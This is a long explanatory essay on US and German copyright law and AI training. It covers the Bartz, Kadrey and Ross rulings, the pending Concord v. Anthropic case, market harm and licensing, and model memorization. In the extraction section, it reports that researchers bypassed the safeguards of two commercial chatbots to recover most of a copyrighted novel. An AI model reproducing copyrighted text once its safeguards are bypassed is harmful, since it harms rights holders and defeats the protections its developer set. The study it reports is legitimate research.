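The source of the headnotes was a minor point in the opinion. Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with a law-firm investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and an employee had posed as a solo practitioner to ask about an account. In a footnote, the judges said this conduct counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. In Alsup's ruling, by contrast, piracy decided part of the case.

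| | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | General chatbot | General models | Legal search engine |
| Purpose | "Exceedingly transformative" | "Highly transformative" | "Minimally transformative at best" |
| Amount | Whole books, reasonable | Whole books, reasonable | Whole headnotes, more than necessary |
| Source | Purchased copies fair, pirated library not | Piracy did not change the result | Bad faith, if it matters, counted against Ross |
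| Result | Split | Fair, on a thin record | Not fair |
| Binds | Only the parties | Only the parties | Federal trial courts in the Third Circuit |

### What Ross left open about generative models

The Third Circuit pointed out that Ross's system returned passages judges had already written and generated no text of its own. The court was not asked, and did not decide, whether a model that produces new text has a different purpose from the texts it learned from. Before the argument, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had listed two more differences: headnotes are not very creative, and Ross competed with Westlaw much more directly than a general chatbot competes with any one publisher.

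Bibas had made the same distinction in the trial court without explaining why it mattered. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) criticized Bibas for not engaging with the plagiarism-detection and library-scanning cases, in which courts found that machine processing of whole works was fair use. Sag calls such uses "nonexpressive" because nobody receives the author's expression. On that theory, Ross should have had an easier case than Anthropic or Meta, since its product could not generate competing headnotes.

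Reactions to the appeal followed the usual split between copyright owners and advocates of wider access. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, thought the decision got the merger doctrine wrong and did fair use a disservice (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). Copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

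Madigan's headline has a basis in the opinion's reasoning, but not in its result. Alsup and Chhabria treated training a language model as the purpose of the copying, while the Third Circuit treated training as a step toward a product and considered what the product was for. A court applying that method to a chatbot would have to decide what the chatbot is for, and chatbots have many uses. A user who asks for a sonnet about a bicycle wants nothing that the mechanic offers, but one who asks how to rebuild a three-speed hub wants what the hub post provides. The purpose looks new if a court describes it as producing text of every kind, but not if it describes it as explaining hub repair. No court has said which description to use.

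### The pending cases

In 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice filed a statement in the litigation against OpenAI. Ross cited the statement to the Third Circuit in support of its own defence. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost a few weeks later. Federal law lets the department argue the government's interests in other people's lawsuits, but judges decide how much weight to give its arguments. Views also differ within the government, since the Copyright Office's study is more cautious about training.

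The OpenAI litigation, still pending in November 2026, combines suits by authors and news publishers, including Ziff Davis, before Judge Stein in New York. Stein must follow Second Circuit precedent, including Leval's opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google*, but is not bound by the Third Circuit's opinion in *Ross*.

*Concord v. Anthropic* is nearer a decision. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued over song lyrics, and both sides have asked Judge Eumi Lee of the Northern District of California for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers' March motion covers 499 songs and asks Lee to reject fair use both for training Claude on the lyrics and for Claude's output of them. Anthropic replied in its April motion that training on lyrics is fair use and that users,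 not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

The later briefs addressed whether Anthropic could justify copying these particular lyrics, a question that *Warhol* raises. Anthropic had said that it had no particular need for these publishers' lyrics. In August the publishers argued that this defeats the fair-use defence, because a company cannot justify taking a work it doesn't need (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). They added that Claude's lyric outputs show why Anthropic copied the songs. In September Anthropic answered that a general-purpose model required it to collect essentially all publicly available text, and that it had picked up the lyrics as a byproduct (PayAuthors, *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all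 public web text*, 2026).

Anthropic did not need any one song, but it did need an enormous amount of text. If a court considers necessity one work at a time, every developer loses the point, because no single work is ever necessary. If it considers the whole collection, the developer always wins the point and, oddly, has a stronger argument the more it copies. The software cases don't settle which approach is right, because the copier in those cases needed one identified program. *Ross* helps the publishers only partly. Ross had ten million free opinions that would have done the same job, but nobody has shown that a developer could build a comparable general model from free and licensed text alone. Whether one could is a factual question, and the answer may change as licensing grows.

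Lee's court had set the hearing for October 21, 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). (Anthropic's filing concerned a side claim about the removal of copyright information, an issue on which the Ninth Circuit had just ruled for the maker of an AI coding tool.) The hearing took place on a Friday, apparently October 30. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. Her irritation is weak evidence of how she will rule, and it concerned output, where the publishers have their strongest facts.

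The publishers have a second suit against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs. In early November a California federal judge dismissed the claims but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

The same court scheduled another fair use hearing for October 30 in *In re Mosaic LLM*, in which authors accuse MosaicML and its parent company, Databricks, of training models on a dataset of pirated books. Because Alsup and Chhabria disagree on the piracy question, a third opinion from the court could matter more than usual, though it would not bind the other judges either.

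### Learning like a human reader

Developers often argue that a model learns from text as a person does, and Judge Alsup gave this argument its most prominent judicial support. He compared Claude to a reader who hopes to become a writer. People may have to pay to get a book, he wrote, but nobody expects them to pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

Chhabria rejected the comparison in his own opinion, arguing that using books to teach children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a fraction of the time. His objection is mostly about the effect of that scale on the market.

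A simpler objection is that the developer makes copies, unlike someone who only reads the hub post, and a human learner who makes copies also needs a defence. An apprentice who photocopies an entire repair manual to avoid buying one has to rely on fair use, even if the apprentice sincerely wants to learn. Section 107 includes teaching, scholarship and research among its examples of purposes that can be fair, but that doesn't excuse every copy a student makes. The Copyright Office makes a similar point in its study.

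The comparison to a human reader also applies to the wrong party. American copyright law treats machines as tools, as the D.C. Circuit held in *Thaler*, so a court must judge the company's conduct. The company copied the hub post while making a product to sell, rather than reading it to learn how to mend hubs.

The analogy holds only in that a model mostly keeps the unprotected parts of a repair guide, which supports the developer on the first fair-use factor. Alsup's version also depends on the reader having obtained the book lawfully, so it did not help Anthropic with its pirated books.

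### A blog post that anyone can read

The mechanic published the hub post on an open page, and a crawler fetched it from the same address a cyclist would use. Nobody pirated it or licensed it to an AI company. None of the three decisions is about text like this, though the lyrics in *Concord* may be close, if Anthropic gathered them from the open web as it describes.

Alsup's rule on piracy probably does not cover the mechanic's post. He condemned downloading works from pirate sites when a company could have bought them or otherwise accessed them lawfully, and fetching a public page is ordinarily lawful access. The mechanic also cannot claim a lost sale, because the post was free.

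Judge Alsup's approval of Anthropic's scanned books doesn't cover a post copied by a crawler. Anthropic could keep those scans because each one replaced a printed copy that it had bought and destroyed, but a crawler's copy replaces nothing. If the developer uses the file for training and related research, the fair-use defence for training probably covers it. If the developer keeps the file in a permanent archive for unspecified future uses, the archive is uncomfortably similar to Anthropic's central library, although its copies were neither bought nor pirated. No court has ruled on that situation.

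How courts judge the purpose of the copying depends largely on the product. If a company trained a general chatbot on billions of pages, including the hub post, Alsup and Chhabria would both call that use transformative. A start-up would be much closer to Ross's position if it copied four hundred repair blogs to train an assistant that answers questions about bicycles, then advertised it as a replacement for searching repair blogs. It could argue that its assistant writes new explanations, which Ross's system did not, and it might win on that point. But it would have trouble explaining why it needed those four hundred blogs when it could have hired mechanics to write guides or paid the bloggers.

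The second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, favors both companies, as it slightly favored Ross in the Third Circuit. The third factor, the amount used, depends on whose measure the judge adopts, but it weighs against a company under either measure if its model can reproduce the post word for word.

Under the rulings so far, the developer of a general model that took the post from the open web probably wins the argument about purpose and has the stronger argument about source. In California and New York it would also have a good argument on amount. In Philadelphia, the mechanic could argue, with appellate authority, that the company took a complete work and that convenience doesn't excuse it. No judge has yet had to decide whether that argument applies to a chatbot. The fourth factor, the effect on the market, also remains to be weighed, and Chhabria thought it would decide many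 such cases.

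## Market harm: lost licences and competing text

Section 107 directs courts to consider how a use affects the "potential market" for a work and the work's value. Both terms cover more than lost sales. The potential market includes uses the owner has not yet tried to sell, and "value" could apply to a text that its author gives away.

Copyright owners who sue AI companies usually allege that the model's output replaces their work, that the developer avoided paying for a licence, or that the model fills the market with new text that competes with the work without copying it. Judges disagree most about the third claim, known as market dilution.

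### Output that replaces the work

A chatbot that recited the hub post on request would give readers a reason not to visit the blog, and judges agree that this counts as market harm. Plaintiffs have had trouble showing that it happens. In *Kadrey*, even prompts designed to make Llama recite its training data produced no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, according to passages of the opinion reproduced on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows the AI lawsuits. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege such output. Alsup did find that Anthropic's pirate library replaced sales, since the company could have bought each book it downloaded, and he counted the fourth factor against that use.

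*Ross* is a stranger case. Ross argued that it had harmed no market for headnotes, since its users never saw any. The Third Circuit gave the factor to Thomson Reuters anyway because, as Brinsa summarises the opinion, Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. (Ross had closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, but courts also ask what would happen if the same conduct became widespread.)

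The court therefore counted harm from a product that repeated none of the copied text. This gives the dilution argument only limited support, because Ross was one company pursuing one rival's customers.

### The circularity objection

Suppose the mechanic announces that any AI company training on the hub post owes $20, and no company pays. The mechanic has lost $20 only if the company needed permission, which it did only if its use was not fair. That is the question before the court, so counting the missing fee as harm assumes that the use was not fair. By the same reasoning, there would be harm in every fair use case, since a critic who quotes two lines of a poem could have paid for them too.

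The usual reply comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 Second Circuit case about company scientists who photocopied journal articles. Publishers had already set up a clearing house that sold photocopying licences. The court counted lost licence fees, but only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Whether a lost fee counts is then a question of fact, which depends on whether people actually buy and sell that kind of permission. For example, hardly anyone sells licences to mock their own songs, so a parodist doesn't deprive the songwriter of a fee.

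The reply only partly removes the circularity. Some companies buy licences because they fear losing on fair use, so uncertainty about the law helps create the market that owners then cite as evidence against the defence.

Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. Chhabria said he did so to avoid circularity, since an owner cannot claim a fee for a transformative use. Alsup thought the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to that market. Bibas reached the opposite result in *Ross*, after changing his mind. In 2023 he had left the fourth factor to a jury, partly because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters would ever train AI on its headnotes or sell them for that purpose. In the 2025 opinion, which Sookman (2025) quotes, he called "data to train legal AIs" an obvious potential market and no longer thought it mattered whether Thomson Reuters had entered it. Sag objected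 that Bibas had ranked the fourth factor above the others, contrary to recent Supreme Court decisions, but conceded that the finding might be reasonable because Ross set out to compete with Westlaw.

The Third Circuit also accepted a potential market for training data. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court as finding that the market for licensing headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing". According to Mills, the judges noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI products on the headnotes, and they held that the absence of outside licences did not disprove a market. Thomson Reuters had refused to license its content to Ross, so an owner can apparently claim harm to a market it keeps entirely to itself.

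Mills goes too far in reading the decision as a rule that training is unfair wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Lost licences were one part of one factor, and Ross had already lost on the purpose factor. The California judges had found the training transformative before they dismissed the lost fees, whereas the Third Circuit had found Ross's use barely transformative before it counted them. All three courts could be applying the same rule, that lost fees matter only when the copier's purpose is close to the owner's. If so, lost fees add weight to a decision about purpose but seldom change it.

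In its report on AI training, the Copyright Office says the market-harm factor should weigh against unlicensed copying where developers can get licences that meet their needs, or probably will be able to. Where the obstacles to licensing some type of work are insurmountable, it sees no working market to harm, and the factor may favour the developer.

### Who sells text, and who gets the money

Developers and copyright owners began signing licensing deals while suing each other, which *AI Litigation v Licensing* (2025) calls unconventional. *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible* (2025) argues that publishers can license their works for training without a special legal scheme. The Copyright Alliance made a similar argument to Judge Stein in a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the OpenAI litigation, citing deals for news, pictures and music.

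The deals most relevant to a blogger involve forum posts. The others in this table are for comparison:

| Date | Text | Buyer | Price | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Associated Press stories | OpenAI | Not disclosed | The agency |
| February 2024 | Reddit posts and comments | Google | About $60 million a year | Reddit |
| February 2024 | Stack Overflow questions and answers | Google | Not disclosed | Stack Overflow |
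| May 2024 | Stack Overflow questions and answers | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Stack Overflow |
| May 2024 | Reddit posts and comments | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Reddit |
| November 2024 | Selected HarperCollins non-fiction books | An AI company | $5,000 a title for three years | Half to the author |
| May 2025 | New York Times articles | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | The newspaper |

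Reuters reported the price of Reddit's deal with Google, and the Wall Street Journal reported the price of Amazon's deal. Before its stock market listing in 2024, Reddit told investors that its data contracts were worth $203 million in total over two to three years. Neither Reddit nor Stack Overflow announced any payment to the people who wrote the posts.

A licence fee may also cover more than permission. Stack Overflow's open licence already allows commercial reuse, so Google and OpenAI were paying largely for a fast, well-organised feed, and Reddit's buyers get a similar one. A developer can therefore argue that forum deals show the value of access but are weak evidence of the price of the right to train on text its crawler can already read.

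*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in the *Bartz* settlement over the piracy claims, after Alsup had ruled that the training was fair use. The settlement is therefore not a licence price, although Mills treats it as a benchmark for unlicensed training.

Individual creators have a few ways to license their work. According to Tech Policy Press, Created By Humans signs up authors and offers their books for training, singly or in batches. The same article describes a "license to scrape" that Calliope Networks designed for people who post videos on YouTube. Both serve creators with a body of work to sell, whereas the writer of a 600-word post has much less to bargain over.

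### Chhabria's case for market dilution

Chhabria starts from the purpose of the fourth factor, which is to determine whether the copying will leave people with less reason to buy the original. A competing work can have that effect without copying anything. Someone who wants a spy novel, and doesn't much mind which, may buy a cheap machine-written one instead of one written by a person.

Courts have rarely had to consider this kind of indirect substitution, because a person who learns from a book can write only so many competing books, a limit that language models don't have. In Chhabria's example, readers would probably keep buying Robert Caro's celebrated biographies of Lyndon Johnson, but an endless supply of machine-written biographies could take much of the market from lesser-known ones, and fewer people would then write them. Copyright exists to encourage that writing, so Chhabria considered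 this harm central to the fair use question, however transformative the training is.

None of this helped the *Kadrey* plaintiffs. Meta's expert had found no sign that Llama reduced sales of their books, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A developer has to prove fair use, but a copyright owner who doesn't rebut the developer's sales figures will probably lose on market harm.

Two days earlier, Alsup had dismissed the same worry in a few lines. He wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well "would result in an explosion of competing works", and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria called the comparison to schoolchildren an "inapt analogy" that ignored the difference in scale.

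The analogy is poor, but Alsup has precedent on his side. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind both judges, considered a company that had copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games for Sega's console. The new games competed with Sega's but did not copy them. The court accepted that they might reduce Sega's sales and still found the copying fair, because trying to keep competitors out runs against the purpose of copyright. Chhabria's supporters can answer that the court thought the loss would be minor, since people who buy one football game often buy another. No court has decided whether *Sega* applies when copying leads to a flood of competing works.

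Dilution, in the form Chhabria proposed, does not give authors a right against competitors. Publishing a machine-written biography does not infringe copyright if the book takes no protected expression from another. The effect of such books matters only in deciding whether the developer's earlier copying is excused. But a company could license every text it trained on, produce an equally good model, and sell just as many competing books without owing the biographers anything beyond the licence fees. The harm to them comes from the existence of a capable model, and unlicensed copying is only one way to build one. A court that takes dilution seriously will therefore have to ask how much worse the model would be without the unlicensed text, and the answer may differ a great deal between novels and repair guides, for example.

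### The Copyright Office's view

The office supported the wider reading before either judge ruled. It admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory", but pointed out that the statute covers any effect on the potential market. It thought the speed and scale of machine writing posed a serious risk to the kinds of works used in training. It gave the example that if thousands of machine-written romances go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones the model was trained on. It also thought that output imitating an author's style could count as market harm, even though copyright does not protect style.

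*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes the report's main conclusion as a refusal to treat training as automatically fair. The report did not conclude that training is generally unfair, but the office was firmer about some uses. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that the office regards large-scale commercial use of copyrighted works to generate competing expressive output, "especially following illegal access", as outside established limits. A service selling novels in the style of the authors it trained on fits that description closely, while a free chatbot that explains torque settings is far from it.

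### Measuring displacement

The best-known attempt to supply the evidence Chhabria asked for is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon. Three AI systems (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and writers with graduate training in creative writing each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Nobel laureates. Readers then compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them. Twenty-eight of the readers had the same graduate training, and the rest were general readers.

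When the researchers merely prompted the AI systems, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writers. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means training it further, on the complete works of individual authors. The experts' preference reversed:

| Expert readers' preference | Prompting only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

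These are odds ratios, so a figure above 1 means that readers favoured the AI text, and a figure below 1 means that they favoured the human text. General readers favoured the fine-tuned text by a wider margin than the experts did. AI detectors flagged 3 percent of the fine-tuned excerpts, compared with 97 percent of the prompted ones. Fine-tuning a model and producing the text cost a median of $81 per author.

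The study shows that training on an author's books can produce a cheap and convincing imitation, but it is weaker evidence about sales. The human competitors were other people imitating the famous authors, so readers never chose between a model's text and the famous author's own. The study also used 450-word excerpts rather than novels, and readers may care who wrote a book. The most striking result depends on fine-tuning a model on one author's complete works. Chhabria wrote in a footnote that training a model specifically to create competing works could be less transformative than training a general one, and the experiment is closer to the former. The results for prompting alone somewhat favour the makers of general chatbots, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

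OpenAI asked Judge Stein to strike the paper and an expert report based on it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The plaintiffs' lawyers responded, and on the same day the same law firm filed a notice about the paper in *In re Mosaic LLM*. Judge Charles Breyer has since moved the hearing in that case from October 30 to December 18, 2026, when he is due to consider fair use and the parties' challenges to each other's experts.

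Economists have measured displacement more directly, though in related markets. Maria del Rio-Chanona and two colleagues (2024) found that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu (2025) found that within eight months of the release, advertised jobs in writing and coding on a large freelancing platform fell 21 percent relative to jobs needing manual skills.

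Both findings suggest that people now ask a chatbot for things they used to ask of, or buy from, other people. Neither separates the effect of training on copyrighted text from the effect of having a chatbot at all, and a court would need that comparison. Paying for the text might not help either. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) makes that argument in its title. This could happen because a developer with a licence may get better text and build a stronger competitor.

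### What market does a free post have?

The fourth factor still applies to the hub post, even though the post has never earned a sale. In 2000 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a breakaway church that had reprinted a book its parent church used to give away, and treated the factor as at worst neutral for the parent church. The mechanic's blog might carry advertisements or bring customers to the workshop. The mechanic might also collect the posts into a book, which is an ordinary potential market.

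Proving that a model replaces a mechanic's post about a repair is harder. The mechanic could show this by getting the model to print the post, or something very close to it. If the model only explains the repair in its own words, the reader gets a method and some facts, which copyright does not protect.

Lost licences look more promising, but the sums per post are small. Reddit told investors it had over a billion posts and 16 billion comments. Spread across all of them, Google's $60 million comes to about a third of a cent each per year. A HarperCollins author's $2,500 for an 80,000-word book would come to just under $19 for 600 words. Neither figure is a market rate for blog posts, but they give an idea of the stakes. This is also why the forum has a market and the blog hardly has one. The forum can sell the mechanic's three paragraphs along with millions of others, but finding the mechanic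 and negotiating a licence for a blog post would cost an AI company more than the post is worth. On the Copyright Office's reasoning, that obstacle could tip the market-harm factor towards the developer.

Dilution is probably what has hurt the mechanic, and it is the hardest harm to argue in court. The mechanic could compare the blog's visits and advertising income before and after machine-written repair guides filled the search results. The developer would reply that its model could have learned hub repair from manuals, other forums or openly licensed text, and that losing one post changed nothing. The last point is not decisive, because courts also consider what would happen if everyone did the same. But the mechanic would still need an expert to separate the effect of training on unlicensed repair posts from everything else that affects the blog's traffic, and the expert would cost far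 more than the post could earn.

The mechanic can more cheaply create evidence of a market beforehand, by attaching RSL terms with a price or joining a collective licensing scheme that takes short texts. An offer that nobody has accepted is weak evidence, but under the Third Circuit's reasoning, the lack of a buyer would not defeat the argument for market harm.

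## Whether the trained model contains a copy

If a model reproduced the hub post, the mechanic would have the clearest evidence of market harm. Without fetching the page, the model could do this only if training had left the post's wording in its weights. Many writers picture a model as an archive containing every post, while developers have often replied that it holds statistics and no text.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that both positions badly oversimplify. A model's weights are too small to hold all of its training text. Meta, for example, trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 60 terabytes of text. The finished weights fill about 140 gigabytes, less than a four-hundredth of that, and no known method can compress ordinary prose that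 much. But a novel takes up only about half a megabyte, so the weights have room for many individual texts.

### How repetition leaves a passage in the weights

Training on a web post once barely changes the model's weights, because millions of other documents change them in other ways. If the same paragraph appears hundreds of times, the adjustments towards its exact wording add up, and eventually the model gives that wording a high probability whenever the opening words appear.

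The parties in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English lawsuit over an image generator, gave the judge an agreed technical description that also applies to text. According to that description, a network can generalize and memorize at the same time, using most of its weights for general patterns and some for individual items. The presumed main cause of memorization is duplication, where the data contains an item many times or the developer runs through the same data too often. Memorization is most common with "outliers", items that do not fit easily with the rest.

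Song lyrics, famous novels and standard software licences appear on thousands of web pages, so they are the texts most likely to end up in the weights. The three paragraphs that the mechanic pasted into the forum appear at least twice. They would appear more often if a few dozen low-quality sites republished the guide without asking, which the mechanic might never find out.

Some memorization may be unavoidable. Haviv and colleagues review theoretical results suggesting that a model must retain some information about its training data to learn certain tasks. The proofs do not show whether that information includes an author's expression or only facts and conventions, which is the distinction that matters in copyright.

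### Extraction as a probability

Memorization refers to what the model's weights hold, and extraction to what the model outputs. In the usual test, researchers take 100 tokens from a text in the training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50 exactly.

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities need not wait for the passage to appear. They multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each of the 50 correct tokens, assuming each time that it has produced the earlier ones correctly. If the average probability per token is *p*, the chance of getting the whole passage in one attempt is *p* multiplied by itself 50 times, or *p*⁵⁰. (The average here is the geometric mean, which gives the same product as the individual probabilities.)

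| Average probability per token | Chance of the exact 50-token passage per attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 1 in a quadrillion |
| 0.9 | About 0.5% |
| 0.99 | About 60% |
| 0.999 | About 95% |

A model that gives each correct next token a 90 percent probability has about a 0.5 percent chance of reciting a 50-token passage in full on one attempt. Someone who tries 200 times has about a 64 percent chance of seeing the passage at least once. Whether a model "can" produce a text therefore depends partly on how many attempts a court counts.

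One unexpected word can also make a model much less likely to reproduce a passage exactly. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to every token in a 50-token stretch of the tablecloth story except "crickets", to which it assigns 0.01, its chance of producing the exact passage is about 0.6 percent. If "crickets" also had a probability of 0.99, the chance would be about 60 percent. The mechanic's most original wording is the hardest to produce by luck, so reproducing it would be strong evidence of memorization.

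Length matters in the same way. If a model had memorized the whole hub post, giving each correct token a probability of 0.99, and a user supplied the first 50 tokens, it would reproduce the remaining 750 exactly in about one attempt in 1,900. These figures assume that the system picks each token at random according to its probability. A system that always picks the most likely token will reproduce a passage every time if each token in it is the model's top choice.

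Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that researchers insist on matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, because shorter ones may be coincidence. This precaution matters more for repair guides than for novels, since plenty of people who have never read the mechanic's blog must have written "remove the axle nuts and lift the wheel out of the frame".

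### What researchers have extracted

Cooper and Lemley's team ran more than 3,000 experiments to test how much of 200 books had been memorized by 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few entirely. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it produced almost the whole novel nearly word for word.

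This is consistent with the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' failure to get Llama to produce more than 50 words of any of their books. Fans, critics and pirates have copied *Harry Potter* across the web more than almost any other book.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards intended to stop them from reciting copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025. For *Harry Potter*, they counted only long stretches that matched the book almost exactly:

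| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to bypass safeguards to extract text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from Gemini or Grok. This difference may matter in court, because a developer can more easily deny responsibility for text that a model produces only when its safeguards are bypassed than for text it produces on request.

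*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama was already known to have memorized heavily, and most of the experiments recovered 10 percent of the book or less. Claude produced nearly all of two of them. The table shows results from the best settings the team found for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. All four models are now old, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app by late November 2025.

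*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning, made a stronger claim. The researchers trained three existing models further on one author's books, then tested them on books left out of this extra training. They reported that the models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a left-out book, text that would have to come from the original training.

Cooper has seen prospective plaintiffs take an interest in the paper, but considers that figure invalid. The researchers generated 100 outputs for each excerpt and counted any run of five words that matched text anywhere in the book. A book divided into 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times as much text as the book. The prompts also included detailed summaries of the excerpts, which may have leaked some of the wording, and the paper has no control experiment to show how many matches would arise by chance.

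Cooper accepts that the models did extract text from some books, in unbroken runs of hundreds of words. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could expose a great deal of undiscovered memorization, and an earlier experiment recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from a fine-tuned ChatGPT. Since Cooper co-wrote both of the book studies above, this is partly an argument between rival research groups. The objection to five-word matches still holds, because thirty thousand attempts at a guide to hub repair would produce matches covering much of the mechanic's post even if the model had never seen it.

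### A post that appeared once

These experiments all tested published books, many of them famous, not obscure blog posts. If most models have not memorized most books, they are even less likely to have memorized a text that appeared once in the training data. A general model probably contains no 50-token passage of the hub post, apart from wording it could have predicted from other repair guides. The three forum paragraphs are slightly more likely to have been memorized because they appeared twice, but that is still very few appearances.

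Failing to extract a text from a model does not prove that the model doesn't contain it, because ordinary testing misses some memorized text. Models can also memorize unusual strings more easily than ordinary prose. Researchers have extracted phone numbers and software keys from models, although copyright would not protect those.

The mechanic could test an open-weight model at home by giving it the opening of the post and calculating the probability of the next 50 tokens. The mechanic would then need to compare that score with another, for example from a similar post written last week, which the model cannot have seen. If the two scores are alike, the model is only good at predicting how mechanics write. Companies that keep their weights private often keep the probabilities private too, so an outsider can usually only ask the model for the text repeatedly.

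### Why lawyers disagree about memorized text

The U.S. Code defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the aid of a machine. A model's weights are stored in files on a disk, and a machine can sometimes reproduce a novel from them. A. Feder Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann conclude that a model is legally a copy of any text it has memorized, meaning that someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the text. The words don't have to be readable in the weights themselves, just as a compressed photograph doesn't have to be visible in its file's raw data.

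Haviv and colleagues answer that memorization and infringement are separate questions. Their main argument is that extracting text from a model is unreliable and often starts with part of the text being sought, whereas ordinary software reproduces a PDF exactly. An encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to contains as much information as an open one, but arguably is not a copy. They compare extraction to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive using specialist tools and prior knowledge.

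The strength of this argument depends on how much of the text the person prompting the model has to supply. A researcher who enters half of the hub post to get the other half is relying heavily on prior knowledge of it. But a few opening words were enough to extract an entire novel, and those words resemble a file name more than a key, because they identify the text but supply very little of it.

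Haviv and colleagues also rely on the rule that direct infringement needs a deliberate act. In a case about a cable company's remote recorders, a federal appeals court held that the subscribers made the recordings, because they chose the programmes. By analogy, the user who asks for a text makes the copy. That may help a developer defend an output, but it is of little help with the weights, because the developer made those, not the user.

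The legal scholar Oren Bracha objects more broadly that copyright protects expression, so a purely physical reproduction falls outside it. Other scholars similarly argue that copying which communicates nothing to anyone does not use the work as a work. This reasoning would excuse text that stays in the weights and is never output, but it applies less clearly to a model that reproduces the text on request.

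The most useful argument for separating memorization from infringement is that memorization tests err in both directions. They flag generic or functional text that nobody owns, such as an instruction to count the pawl springs. They also miss infringement that repeats no wording, as when a model writes a new story about a novelist's characters. A 50-token match is evidence about what the weights contain, but it doesn't establish whether those tokens include protected expression.

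In the United States, treating the weights as a copy would not settle whether training infringes copyright. Judge Alsup assumed in *Bartz* that each trained Claude model contained compressed copies of the books, and he still found the training fair. Whether the weights are a copy would matter more for a company that copies a finished model without having trained it, and it matters most in countries without a general fair use defence.

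### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the memorized lyrics were reproductions inside the models themselves. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the lyrics are "reproducibly included in the models" and notes that the court took the outputs as proof.

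The judges reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be coincidence. They found that the model reproduced the lyrics even though it held them only as probability values, because European law covers reproduction in any form. OpenAI could not rely on the exception for text and data mining, since analysing a text does not require keeping it. The court also held OpenAI liable for the outputs, as a separate infringement. The case was still under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it in January 2026.

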